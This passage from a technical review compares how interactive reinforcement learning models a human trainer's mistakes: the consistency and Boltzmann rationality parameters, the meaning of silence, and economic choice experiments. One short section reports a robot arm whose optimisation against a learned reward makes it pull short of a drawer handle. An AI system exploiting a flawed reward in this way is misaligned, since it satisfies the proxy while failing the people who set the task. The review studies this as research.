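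The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because Advise received the true value of C in every case, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with a perfect trainer. But the other methods have no parameter for consistency, so they would have needed new settings for each trainer. When Griffith and colleagues varied the number of points per label in Action Biasing, 1,000 points helped the agent in Pac-Man at C = 0.8 but badly hurt its performance at C = 0.55, where zero points worked best.

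Unlike Advise's C, the other three methods' settings also depend on the size of the game. In a six-by-six Frogger with four cars and 33,360 states, Advise still beat the agent without a trainer, but the other methods made almost no difference. To help, their influence would have had to start higher and fade more slowly.

### Assuming the wrong consistency

A designer will rarely know C exactly. To test how much this matters, Griffith and colleagues kept the true C at 0.8, with labels on half the actions, and set Advise's estimate of C to 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as one without a trainer. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster in both games than it did with the correct value.

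As the assumed C approaches 1, the weight on each label grows without limit, and the agent takes the action with the highest net label count. Suppose the first label in a state mistakenly marks Down as "right". The agent goes Down on every visit until the count returns to zero. Each further label lowers the count by 0.6 on average, so this takes about 1.7 labels. That is about three visits if the trainer labels half the actions, and about 170 if the trainer labels one in a hundred.

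This explains why Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a poor policy when feedback is very infrequent. They still recommend the closest possible overestimate of C, which is reasonable only if labels are plentiful. The benefit they saw may also come partly from the agent's other half, Bayesian Q-learning, which they say settles too quickly on its own estimates. Extra weight on the labels could have offset this.

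### Advice that the agent simply follows

How consistent a trainer has to be also depends on how the agent uses the feedback. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that wipes a table and has to move a cup out of the way. The task has 53 states and seven actions. Finishing earns 1 point, and an irrecoverable mistake, such as trying to pick up the sponge while holding the cup, loses 1 point and ends the attempt. The trainer was a program that had already learned the task. On a quarter of the steps, it gave advice, telling the robot which action to take next rather than labeling actions.

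When 80% of the advice was correct, the robots did no better than robots without a trainer. At 95%, they did about as well as with perfect advice. A small change in consistency matters this much because the robot acts on each piece of advice when it arrives. At 80%, bad advice affects 5% of steps, so only 36% of 20-step stretches are free of it, compared with 78% when 95% of the advice is correct.

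When only 75% of the advice was correct, the robots' reward fell slightly as the trainer gave it more often. Cruz and colleagues also tested robots that ignored some of the advice at random. Ignoring three quarters of it helped when the advice was poor. Robots that ignored that much still did much better with perfect advice than robots without a trainer.

A trainer with a consistency of 0.8 can still be useful. Advise benefited from such a trainer in both games because it pools repeated labels and weighs them against the agent's own experience. Advice in the cleaning task is more informative than a label because it names one action out of seven. If the trainer names the right action 80% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other six, one piece of advice multiplies the odds of the named action against any other by 24. The robots did not benefit from this information because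 they followed the advice instead of treating it as evidence.

Cruz and colleagues also compared trainers with different experience. The robot can clean the table by a shorter or a longer route, and the trainer that earned the most reward while learning had mostly used the shorter one. It had never visited some states, so it had no basis for advice there. A trainer that had explored both routes earned less reward, but the robots it advised learned faster and collected more. The first trainer's bias is systematic, so its average consistency is a poor guide to the quality of its advice in any one state.

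### Assuming the wrong rationality coefficient

Ghosal and colleagues asked the corresponding question about β. Their agents had to infer a reward function that assigned a reward to each of the four colours of square in ten-by-ten grids. A simulated trainer gave five pieces of feedback, which were all demonstrations, all comparisons, or all decisions about where to stop a robot along its path. The agent updated its beliefs over 1,000 candidate reward functions and planned with the average. They scored the agent by its regret, which is 0 if it does as well as an agent that knows the reward and 1 if it does no better than chance.

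One version of the agent always assumed β = 1, another was given the true β, and a third estimated β beforehand from 20 pieces of feedback about known reward functions. With trainers who followed the Boltzmann model, the estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average, and the third version did almost as well as the one given the true β. The version that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the trainer was noisier than β = 1 implies. When the trainer was more accurate, the rewards it inferred were further from the true ones, but the resulting behaviour was about as good.

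Overestimating β is harmful because it makes the agent too confident in a reward function that may rest on a mistake. As shown earlier, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially with the assumed β. Ghosal and colleagues also claim that if the trainer never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β. Their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. For example, if a perfect trainer picks Left over Right, the true gap of 4 gives that choice a probability of 98.2% at β = 1, but a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. A weaker claim is enough to explain their result. In a comparison, a correct choice has a probability of at least one half under the true values, however low the assumed β is, so underestimating β never makes a correct answer strong evidence against the true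 reward function.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

Overestimating C helped in Pac-Man and Frogger, but overestimating β was the harmful error in the grids. The amount of feedback explains part of the difference. The agents in the grids had five pieces of feedback and no reward from the environment, so nothing could correct a mistake. Griffith and colleagues warn about feedback this sparse. The agents in the two games kept receiving labels for 300 episodes and also learned from reward.

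The two parameters also change the agent's conclusions in different ways. Suppose a trainer with β = 0.1 compares Left with Down five times. The most likely result is four correct answers and one mistake. If the agent uses a constant error rate, Left is ahead by three answers, so the agent prefers Left whether it assumes C = 0.8 or C = 0.99, and is only more certain with the higher value.

Suppose the agent uses the Boltzmann model to decide between the true values and a rival theory in which Down is 0.1 points better than Left. With the correct β of 0.1, the five answers favour the true values by about 2.5 to 1. With an assumed β of 1, they favour the rival theory by about 590 to 1, because a mistake across a 10-point gap would then be almost impossible. Overestimating C gives every label the same extra weight, but overestimating β gives the most extra weight to mistakes on obvious questions.

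### What a fitted β can absorb

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated trainers with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some were optimistic, and "extremal" ones focused on the most intense moment of an experience. Each made Boltzmann errors with β = 1, based on values distorted by its bias.

When the agent learned from demonstrations, estimating β lowered the regret for short-sighted and extremal trainers but not for optimists. For a trainer who was both short-sighted and extremal, the regret was 0.37 when the agent assumed β = 1, 0.11 when it estimated β, and 0.05 when it knew the exact biases. The margins of error on the last two figures overlap, but in many of the other tests the agent that knew the bias had much lower regret than the one that estimated β.

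Much of the benefit seems to come simply from using a lower β. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β for short-sighted trainers from 1 to 0.5, the agent performed closer to the one that used the estimated β. When they raised the default to 5, it fell further behind. A lower β makes the agent more cautious about everything the trainer does, but gives it no information about the direction of the trainer's errors.

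When trainers were strongly optimistic or pessimistic, the Boltzmann model came close to reproducing their behaviour under no combination of reward function and β. The best-fitting β also changed from one reward function to another, so an estimate from known reward functions did not carry over to a new one. The model fitted very short-sighted trainers well, but it did so about equally well under many different reward functions, so the agent could not identify the true one.

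Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. A low guess is less safe if the agent also decides what kind of feedback to ask for. At high β, a demonstration is more informative than a comparison because the trainer picks from many possibilities. At low β, the trainer often picks something uninformative, and a well-chosen comparison prevents this by offering only two options. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. An agent that assumed 1 for both chose its questions badly, partly because it underestimated how reliable the comparisons were.

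The last study was a small one with seven people. Demonstrations were hard to give because the character moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. Estimating β helped with demonstrations (p = 0.02), and it helped most when the agent chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference with comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The p-values may be too small because they come from 35 trials, five per person, and trials by the same person are not independent.

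### Trainers that err in different ways

Varying C or β shows the effect of a wrong parameter, but the noise model may also be wrong in other ways. Besides trainers that make mistakes at a constant rate, make Boltzmann errors or answer "equal", *B-Pref* includes one that skips a comparison if both clips earn too little reward. Another is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of each clip. A moment ten steps before the end counts only 35% as much as the last one.

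The thresholds for "equal" and for skipping rise as the agent improves, because each is set at 10% of the agent's current average score over a stretch as long as the clip. If the agent averages 600 points in 1,000 steps, for example, the threshold for a 50-step clip is 3 points. Without this adjustment, a threshold that suits a beginner would be too low for an expert.

Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. They compared the results with agents trained directly on the true reward and showed the losses in charts but not in tables. Both algorithms did fairly well with a perfect trainer and with the trainers that skip or answer "equal". Both often did poorly with the trainers that make mistakes at a constant rate or make Boltzmann errors.

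The results with Boltzmann errors were poor even though both algorithms learn rewards with the two-option Boltzmann formula, which is the right kind of noise model for that trainer. A correct model lets the agent judge how much to trust an answer, but it cannot restore information that the noise has destroyed, so some loss is unavoidable when the number of comparisons is limited.

On the harder of the two walking tasks, which uses a four-legged robot, the trainers that skip or answer "equal" produced better agents than the perfect trainer. "Equal" answers probably help because they indicate that the gap is small, whereas a perfect trainer names a winner however small the difference, which makes small gaps look large under the Boltzmann formula. In a related test, agents that asked about pairs they were unsure of learned better than agents that asked about random pairs, even though they received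 more "equal" answers.

Lee and colleagues tried to protect PEBBLE from mistakes made at a constant rate with label smoothing, which trains the agent as if each answer were 95% certain instead of 100%. The gains were marginal. This is not very surprising, because smoothing, unlike a lapse rate, does not limit how much a single mistake can affect training. When the learned rewards for two options differ greatly, an answer that contradicts them still incurs a penalty almost proportional to the difference, about 95% as large as it would be without smoothing.

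### The same number of errors in different places

The trainers in *B-Pref* do not all make the same number of errors, so the results cannot show whether it matters which answers are wrong. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) reversed a fixed share of a perfect trainer's answers, between 10% and 40%, and varied which ones. "Uniform" noise reverses answers at random, as a constant error rate does. "Margin" noise reverses answers about the pairs with the closest rewards, as learned by the agent. "Distance" noise reverses answers about stretches of behaviour with similar states and actions.

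Their agents used *RIME* (2024), a method designed to detect and correct mistaken comparisons by checking them against the learned rewards. The table shows the average final score over five runs (higher is better).

| Task | Share of answers reversed | Uniform | Margin | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 10% | 848 | 918 | 777 |
| Two-legged walker | 30% | 363 | 498 | 517 |
| Running cheetah | 10% | 652 | 550 | 585 |
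| Running cheetah | 30% | 473 | 182 | 381 |
| Four-legged walker | 10% | 575 | 460 | 443 |
| Four-legged walker | 30% | 313 | 195 | 214 |

In two of the three tasks, errors on close pairs did more harm than random errors. On the two-legged walker at a 30% error rate, they did the least harm, as one would expect. The filter is probably the reason they did more harm elsewhere, because it detects answers that clash with the learned rewards, and a wrong answer about a close pair doesn't clash with them much. Li and colleagues found that methods without such a filter often did better. On the running cheetah, *RIME* was the best method in only 6% of cases.

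These results do not show that Boltzmann errors are worse than constant ones. Margin noise makes the trainer wrong about all the closest pairs, whereas a Boltzmann trainer is right about close pairs at least half the time. Margin noise therefore gives misleading information about pairs on which a Boltzmann trainer would give almost no information. The averages are also uncertain. The score of 575 has a standard deviation of 270, and noise that depends on the pair was worse than uniform noise in 83% of comparisons at the 10% level but in only 46% at the 20% level.

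Li and colleagues also used trainers whose errors nobody had designed. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, a family of AI models that interpret images, to compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on pairs in which the pole leaned at similar angles. An agent trained on its answers scored −201, while one trained on answers with the same share of random errors scored −2,237, so errors on close pairs did much less damage here. The larger models made fewer errors, and random errors at the same rates did less damage than the models' own, though these results come from single runs. In a harder task with a robot arm and a football, the agent did not learn to succeed from any of the models' answers.

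A trainer can also combine the two patterns. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models text labelers as making a Boltzmann choice, which outside factors then reverse with a probability that depends on the pair. The combined trainer in *B-Pref* is similar, but its reversal rate is constant.

Human comparisons can contradict the reward more often than any of these simulated trainers do. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports two sets of human comparisons, from a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, that contradicted the task's reward 60% and 55% of the time. A trainer with C above 0.5 or a positive β would contradict it less than half the time. The paper treats the disagreement as noise and imitates it by adding errors to simulated comparisons of a four-legged robot. Every method got worse as the error rate approached 50%. But random errors alone would not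 push disagreement above 50% unless the sample is small. The people may instead have judged the hand by something the reward does not measure, such as how natural its movements looked.

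## Experiments with human trainers of agents

Studies with people can reveal errors that simulations leave out, but most test a noise model indirectly, by checking whether an agent that assumes the model learns well. An agent can learn well even if the model describes its trainer badly, so the agent's success is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

### More than one way to win

Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to label videos of Pac-Man, which the experimenters had made by playing the game themselves. Pac-Man paused after each move so that the volunteer could press one key for a correct action or another for a bad one. All the volunteers labeled the same moves, as did the simulated teacher described earlier, which labels a move correct only if it comes from the teacher's one winning policy.

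Agents then learned the game from reward, with help from one set of labels. They all used C = 0.7 and the form of Advise that treats each action separately. Since every agent eventually found an optimal policy, Cederborg and colleagues compared how good the policies were on average over 1,000 games of learning.

| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
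| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

When volunteers had no instructions about silence, their labels raised the score by 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second, while the simulated teacher's labels raised it by 18 on each. The published margins of error are too narrow, because they treat 30 training runs on one person's labels as independent. But even if all the variation came from differences between people, the volunteers would still be clearly ahead on both boards. The use of only one simulated teacher is a more serious weakness, because a teacher with a different winning policy might have scored higher or lower.

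Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated teacher to do better. It was reliable in dangerous states where only one move escapes the ghost, but they think it did worse because it rejected other ways of winning, whereas people approved of several good strategies. They write in the abstract only that this "might" explain the result, but state it as fact in the conclusion. They don't report how often people approved of moves that the simulated teacher rejected, which would have tested the explanation. The simulated teacher also gave no label to moves it had never tried while learning, so people may simply have labeled more moves.

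If the explanation is right, it is evidence against the assumption that a trainer has only one optimal action in mind. The simulated teacher fits that assumption perfectly and never makes a mistake about its chosen action. People who approve of other winning moves are less consistent when measured against the simulated teacher's policy, yet their labels were more useful. Griffith and colleagues had supposed that a person would choose one optimal action far more often than the rest, but these volunteers apparently did not think that way.

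No agent in the study used the one-optimum form of Advise, so how much it would have lost is unknown. A few labels would do little harm. If Left and Up both win and each has one "right" label at C = 0.7, that form gives them 35% each and the other two actions 15% each. As shown earlier, the problem arises only when both actions have many labels.

Cederborg and colleagues also chose 0.7 without measuring it. Their results support the claim that people's labels help an agent with C set to 0.7, which is narrower than their conclusion that Advise's assumptions about people are reasonable. The agents might have done just as well if the volunteers had been right 95% of the time about obvious moves and 55% of the time about close calls.

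### Silence as feedback

On average, the volunteers gave no label 30% of the time, and Advise learns nothing from those moves. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues gave silence a meaning in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). In their model, the trainer first judges whether the agent took the correct action and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who considers the action correct stays silent with probability q₊ and otherwise says "right". A trainer who considers it incorrect stays silent with probability q₋ and otherwise says "wrong". The probability of silence is therefore

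$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_+ + \varepsilon\,q_-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\,q_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,q_-$$

Trainers judge actions according to the fixed-consistency model with C = 1 − ε, and each state has one correct action. The new assumption is that trainers can differ in when they give feedback. Balanced trainers usually label both correct and incorrect actions. Reward-focused trainers usually praise correct actions and stay silent about incorrect ones, while punishment-focused trainers usually criticize incorrect actions and stay silent about correct ones. Inactive trainers seldom label anything.

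In two online studies, people taught an animated dog to chase rats. They used a balanced strategy in 93 training sessions, a reward-focused one in 125, a punishment-focused one in 6 and an inactive one in 3. The 2014 paper reports these figures as numbers of participants, but only 169 people took part. A longer paper by Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, correctly reports them as numbers of sessions.

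Recruitment accounts for much of the large share of reward-focused sessions. The researchers had looked for volunteers on dog-training forums, and dog trainers often learn to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. When they later paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to do the same task, 86% of sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. These figures exclude sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task. Whether the agent looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference.

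The meaning of silence can also change during a session. About 7% of sessions in the first study began as reward-focused and ended as balanced. One participant let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, then punished later ones. The model cannot represent such a change, although 85% of sessions in that study kept to one strategy.

### What an agent loses by ignoring silence

Suppose a reward-focused trainer judges actions correctly 80% of the time. The trainer stays silent about 10% of the actions they consider correct and 90% of those they consider incorrect. The last column of the table shows how each response changes the odds that the action is correct.

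| Response | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 72% | 18% | multiplied by 4 |
| "Wrong" | 2% | 8% | divided by 4 |
| Silence | 26% | 74% | divided by 2.8 |

A label has the same weight as in Advise, but most of the evidence against an incorrect action now comes from silence. The trainer praises 18% of incorrect attempts and criticizes 8%, so if the agent ignores silence, the net label count of an incorrect action rises by 0.1 per attempt on average. If the trainer made the same errors but stayed silent only 10% of the time in both cases, the count would fall by 0.54 per attempt.

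An agent that always takes the action with the highest count could therefore settle on a wrong action after one mistaken "right". The correct action's count would rise by 0.7 per attempt, but only if the agent tried it. For this trainer, a wrong action's count falls only when the error rate is below 10%, and at 8.5% it would fall by just 0.015 per attempt.

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on the model. SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, needs values for q₊ and q₋ in advance. If it assumes that they are equal, it ignores silence, just as Advise does. I-SABL infers them. Once labels have made the correct action clear in some states, the algorithm can check whether the trainer was silent there more often after correct actions or after incorrect ones. In each state, it then chooses the action with the highest value of

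$$\Delta_a + k\,n_a$$

where n_a is the number of times the trainer stayed silent after action a, and k is the weight of a silence relative to a label. For the trainer in the table, k is about −0.75, so four silences count as much as three "wrong" labels.

In the experiments with people, a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog had to run towards the correct side. The first study compared SABL, set to ignore silence, with two algorithms that turn "right" and "wrong" into rewards of +1 and −1. The dog learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% with the other two algorithms.

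This is good evidence for treating labels as information about the correct action, though the comparison wasn't entirely fair. SABL used only the last label a trainer gave to each action, which let trainers correct mistakes, while the algorithms it was compared with added up all the labels. The result also isn't evidence about the size of the error rate. With silence ignored, SABL picks the action with the highest net label count, so it would have made the same choices with any assumed ε below one half.

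In the second study, the dog learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. The two learned at about the same speed at first, and I-SABL became faster only after it had enough labels to infer the trainer's strategy. SABL did much worse than in the first study, which Loftin and colleagues attribute to the larger share of dog trainers. Trainers were reward-focused at the start of 75% of sessions, compared with 44% in the first study. However, only 26 people in the second study finished training an agent.

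In a grid world with 192 candidate policies, SABL needed 65 steps to identify the policy of a simulated reward-focused trainer when it knew the trainer's strategy, and 153 when it ignored silence. I-SABL needed 69. When SABL wrongly took silence for approval, it failed to learn the policy in most runs, so an agent that doesn't know what a trainer's silence means is safer ignoring it than guessing.

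Cederborg and colleagues did try guessing what silence meant. In Pac-Man, counting silence as approval helped, even when they had told people that it would count as disapproval. This seems to contradict the finding that silence often means "wrong", but the test could not isolate what people meant. Labeling every move in the videos "right" also worked better than labeling every move "wrong", because the players in the videos were better than random, and random play almost always loses. Counting silence as approval may therefore have helped only because most of the moves were decent.

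Telling people that silence meant approval made their labels less useful. They were told to say "correct" only if they were sure Pac-Man had taken the best action, so they probably withheld praise from many good moves.

### Approval that fades with distance

SABL and I-SABL expect the same response to every incorrect action. In the model by He and colleagues introduced earlier, praise fades with distance from the trainer's preferred action, λ, by the factor

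$$g(a) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\lambda)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The probabilities of the two labels are

$$P(\text{positive} \mid a) = \mu_+\, g(a), \qquad P(\text{negative} \mid a) = \mu_-\,\big(1 - 0.99\, g(a)\big)$$

and silence takes up the rest. The factor of 0.99 leaves a small chance of criticism even for the best action. With μ₊ = μ₋ = 0.8 and σ = 1, the trainer responds as follows.

| Distance from the preferred action | Positive | Negative | Silence |
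|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 1 | 49% | 32% | 20% |
| 2 | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 1% | 79% | 20% |

Silence carries almost no information here because μ₊ and μ₋ are equal. If μ₊ were larger, silence would become more common as distance increased and would be evidence against an action.

The model combines features of the two main ones. As in the fixed-consistency model, the trainer has one best action in mind and judges single actions. As in the Boltzmann model, the trainer mistakes an action for the best one more easily when the two are close. If value fell with the square of distance, g(a) would equal exp(−β × value gap) for some β, which is the Boltzmann model's odds of choosing a over the best action. But value need not follow distance, as the earlier Pac-Man example showed.

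Distance also lets the agent learn about actions it has not tried. Suppose the trainer praises point 3 in a row of six. With σ = 1, point 4 is now about 55 times as likely to be the best as point 6. Under I-SABL's model, the praise lowers both points' chances of being the best equally.

He et al. tested this with 40 people who trained the virtual dog. The rat came from one of four sides, each with six points, and usually ran to the same point on that side or to a neighbouring one. Each person trained three algorithms in random order without knowing which was which. One was their own algorithm, ABLUF, which estimates both the preferred action and σ from the labels. Another was I-SABL with ε = 0.1. The third was UCB, which treats labels as rewards and favours actions it has seldom tried. ABLUF needed fewer steps, caught more rats per step and ended with a policy closer to the optimal one (p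 < 0.01 for each).

The task suited the model because the dog's chance of catching the rat fell steadily with the dog's distance from the rat's favourite point. A greater distance therefore always meant a wider value gap, and people who responded to distance would have given much the same labels as people who responded to value.

In a second study, 40 students taught a lamp which of ten brightness levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. They labeled the lamp's choices or, in one condition, set the level themselves. The table shows the average number of steps per activity and the discomfort, measured as the sum of the squared distances between each level tried and the preferred one.

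| Method | Steps | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| Setting the level directly | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| I-SABL | 8.2 | 23.2 |
| UCB | 14.7 | 40.5 |

People took longer to find their favourite light level themselves than ABLUF took to find it from their labels. He et al. observed that people overshot, for instance switching from a very bright level to a very dark one, and had to compare similar levels before choosing. Advise treats wrong labels as errors in passing on an answer the trainer already knows, which doesn't fit a trainer who does not know the right answer in advance.

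He and colleagues also simulated trainers whose feedback did not follow the Gaussian model. They drew the probabilities of each response at random, requiring only that the best action receive the most praise and the least criticism. ABLUF still did better than I-SABL and UCB, so its advantage cannot be due only to the Gaussian's exact shape. Estimating σ also mattered, because versions with a fixed σ did poorly when the value was wrong.

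### Error rates and value gaps

The fixed-consistency and Boltzmann models disagree mainly about how a trainer's error rate changes with the value gap, and none of these studies measured that relationship. Cederborg and colleagues did not report an error rate. In the lamp study, the only record of the right answer was the level each student settled on.

Loftin and colleagues estimated error rates, but in a task where the rates could not vary with the gap in value between actions. One direction chased the rat away and the other three all failed, so every mistake was about equally bad. The average error rate was 8.5% for the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. Some errors were plainly slips. One person kept hitting the wrong buttons at first, and another had trouble with the timing. These slips support the idea of a faulty channel between trainer and agent.

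These estimates may be too low because they come only from labeled actions. The reward-focused trainer in the earlier table misjudges 20% of actions but stays silent about most of the bad ones. If the agent acts correctly 80% of the time, only 8% of that trainer's labels are wrong.

Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) came closer to measuring the effect of the gap in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*. They had 22 people label a robot arm's moves as it tried to lower a cup over a small robot. A fully trained program ranked the five possible actions in each state from worst to best. Huang and colleagues used these ranks to calculate each person's "strictness", which is high if the person praises only highly ranked actions and criticises only poor ones. Most people scored between 50% and 70%. Huang and colleagues concluded that people are more lenient than a perfect trainer,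 partly because they recognise several ways to do the task.

That agrees with the explanation for the Pac-Man result, but the measure cannot distinguish leniency from carelessness. If someone pressed the buttons at random, the actions they praised would be as good on average as the ones they criticised, and they would score 50%. The measure also gives each person a single number, so it cannot show whether errors were concentrated among actions with similar ranks. Asking people how accurate they are would not help either, because eight of the 22 rated their own accuracy at 99% or more, and self-ratings had no significant correlation with measured accuracy (p = 0.13).

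Leniency can help or hurt, depending on which moves the trainer approves. In Pac-Man, people apparently approved of other moves that also led to a win. Huang and colleagues simulated trainers who approved of inferior moves in a taxi game. The agent learned less as the trainer became more lenient, and with enough leniency it could not learn the task.

Errors may also depend on the state. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) argue that a single consistency value cannot describe a trainer who misunderstands only part of a task. Their algorithm decides separately for each state how much to trust a person's advice. It checks whether the advice for that state stays the same and whether following it has led to high reward. It can also use slow responses and facial movements as signs that the person is unsure.

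Scherf and colleagues first simulated a trainer who gave bad advice in one state of a small grid world. When the bad advice varied, checking consistency and reward helped the agent learn faster than a rival method that reduced trust in the trainer equally in all states. When the trainer repeated the same bad advice, the advantage disappeared until they added simulated signs of the trainer's doubt that were right 95% of the time. Real signals could be much less useful, because a person with a false belief may feel no doubt. Scherf and colleagues also tested the algorithm with 28 people in robot sorting tasks and report that it did better than the rival method.

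The most direct evidence about the value gap comes from comparisons rather than labels. In *S-EPOA* (2024), a paper on stretches of behaviour that are hard to tell apart, people watched pairs of videos and chose the one that better met a goal, such as making a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible. Their choices agreed with the true reward less often as the difference in total reward shrank. A fixed consistency rate makes errors equally likely on every pair, so it does not fit comparisons of this kind. The Boltzmann model predicts the decline, but so do models with normally distributed errors, or with Boltzmann errors plus a lapse rate. To tell these models apart, researchers would need precise error rates for very unequal pairs, where mistakes are rare.

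The size of the gap also depends on what people are judging. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two Boltzmann models of people's choices between stretches of behaviour and found that the one based on regret fitted better than the one based on total reward. If people judge by regret but a researcher sorts pairs by total reward, some apparent errors across wide gaps will be sound judgments of regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that total reward remains appealing because it makes learning simpler.

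Ratings raise the same difficulty. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour with similar total reward. The paper suggests that these ratings express preferences the reward does not capture, but the differences could equally be the random errors that the Boltzmann model predicts when rewards are nearly equal. Having each person rate the same stretches twice would help distinguish the two explanations, since only random errors should change from one rating to the next.

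A low overall error rate does not show that labels are good enough. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), the paper's authors compared stretches of behaviour by a simulated robot arm, and their answers matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided. A program learned to score behaviour from these answers, then searched for movements with high scores. With the gentlest search and 300 of one author's answers, the arm opened a drawer in all 20 runs. With a harder search, it never opened the drawer because it made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The 97.6% figure does not show which pairs the labelers got wrong, and it excludes the pairs they could not decide, which were probably among the closest.

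## Choice experiments in economics and psychology

Economists and psychologists have tested models with constant and value-dependent error rates on people who choose between gambles, such as a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. They can ask each person the same question several times and often pay out one of the answers at random, so a careless answer can cost money. But most of these questions have no correct answer. Someone who takes the sure $3 may dislike risk, so researchers have to infer people's preferences and their errors from the same choices.

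### How often people change their answers

When people choose between the same two gambles again within a short time, they commonly switch their choice in 15% to 30% of cases. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010) report this range in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, citing seven studies published between 1951 and 1998.

A person switches when exactly one of the two answers is an error. If each answer is an error with probability e, independently of the other, this happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Switching rates of 15% to 30% therefore correspond to error rates of about 8% to 18%. A trainer with C = 0.8 would switch 32% of the time, slightly more than most of these people did. As with repeated labels, systematic bias does not show up in these rates.

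### Constant errors and noisy values

Two 1994 papers in *Econometrica* compared theories of choice under risk but modeled these errors differently. The standard one, expected utility theory, values a gamble by the utility of each payoff weighted by its probability. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed that people make errors at the same rate on every question. Economists call such an error a tremble, as if the person's hand had slipped. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, added random noise to the difference in value between the two gambles. This is a Fechner model, named after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. A Fechner model with logistic noise is the Boltzmann model for two options.

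Camerer and Harless analyzed several thousand choices from 23 data sets. Expected utility theory fitted poorly when the two gambles in a pair offered different possible payoffs, and better when they offered the same ones. Hey and Orme asked people 100 questions on two occasions and concluded that, for many of them, several more elaborate theories were not clearly better than expected utility.

The choice of error model can determine whether a theory seems to fail. Suppose someone prefers a sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Under expected utility theory, this divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four but cannot reverse the preference. The table shows how often the person would give each pair of answers if the theory were true. For the Fechner model, the differences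 are 2 and 0.5, and β is 1.

| Answers to the two questions | Constant error rate of 20% | Fechner model |
|---|---|---|
| $3 both times | 64% | 55% |
| $3, then $4 | 16% | 33% |
| $4, then $3 | 16% | 7% |
| $4 both times | 4% | 5% |

If many more people switch from the $3 gamble to the $4 gamble between the two questions than switch the other way, a researcher who assumes a constant error rate will reject expected utility theory. A researcher who assumes a Fechner model may attribute the same imbalance to noise. Even with this noise, however, a person who prefers the $3 gamble would still choose it more than half the time on both questions.

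### Both models on the same data

The two 1994 papers also fitted their models differently. One pooled all the participants and the other treated each person separately, so their results do not show which error model is better. In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) combined each error model with each of nine theories of preference. They fitted all 18 combinations to the answers of each of Hey and Orme's 80 participants, using the first occasion, the second, and both together.

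For a constant error rate, the best fit is simply the one with the fewest mistakes. If a theory mispredicts m of a person's N answers, the highest possible log-likelihood is

$$m \ln\frac{m}{N} + (N-m)\ln\frac{N-m}{N}$$

Unlike in the Fechner model, a mistake counts the same whatever the value gap.

Carbone and Hey ranked the 18 combinations for each person, penalizing extra parameters. The first two rows of the table show the number of people whose top-ranked combination used each error model. The last two show the number for whom one error model ranked significantly higher, at the 5% level, across all nine theories.

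| Number of people, out of 80 | First occasion | Second occasion | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination has constant errors | 60 | 56 | 49 |
| Best combination has Fechner noise | 20 | 24 | 31 |
| Constant errors rank higher overall | 23 | 10 | 21 |
| Fechner noise ranks higher overall | 19 | 25 | 32 |

Constant errors ranked first in most cases largely because they worked well with one theory, a version of rank-dependent utility in which people distort probabilities. With plain expected utility, the Fechner model fitted more people better on both occasions. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one error model for everybody would be seriously misleading. They suggested that errors depend on how a person decides, since someone who distorts probabilities before weighing the payoffs can go wrong at more steps.

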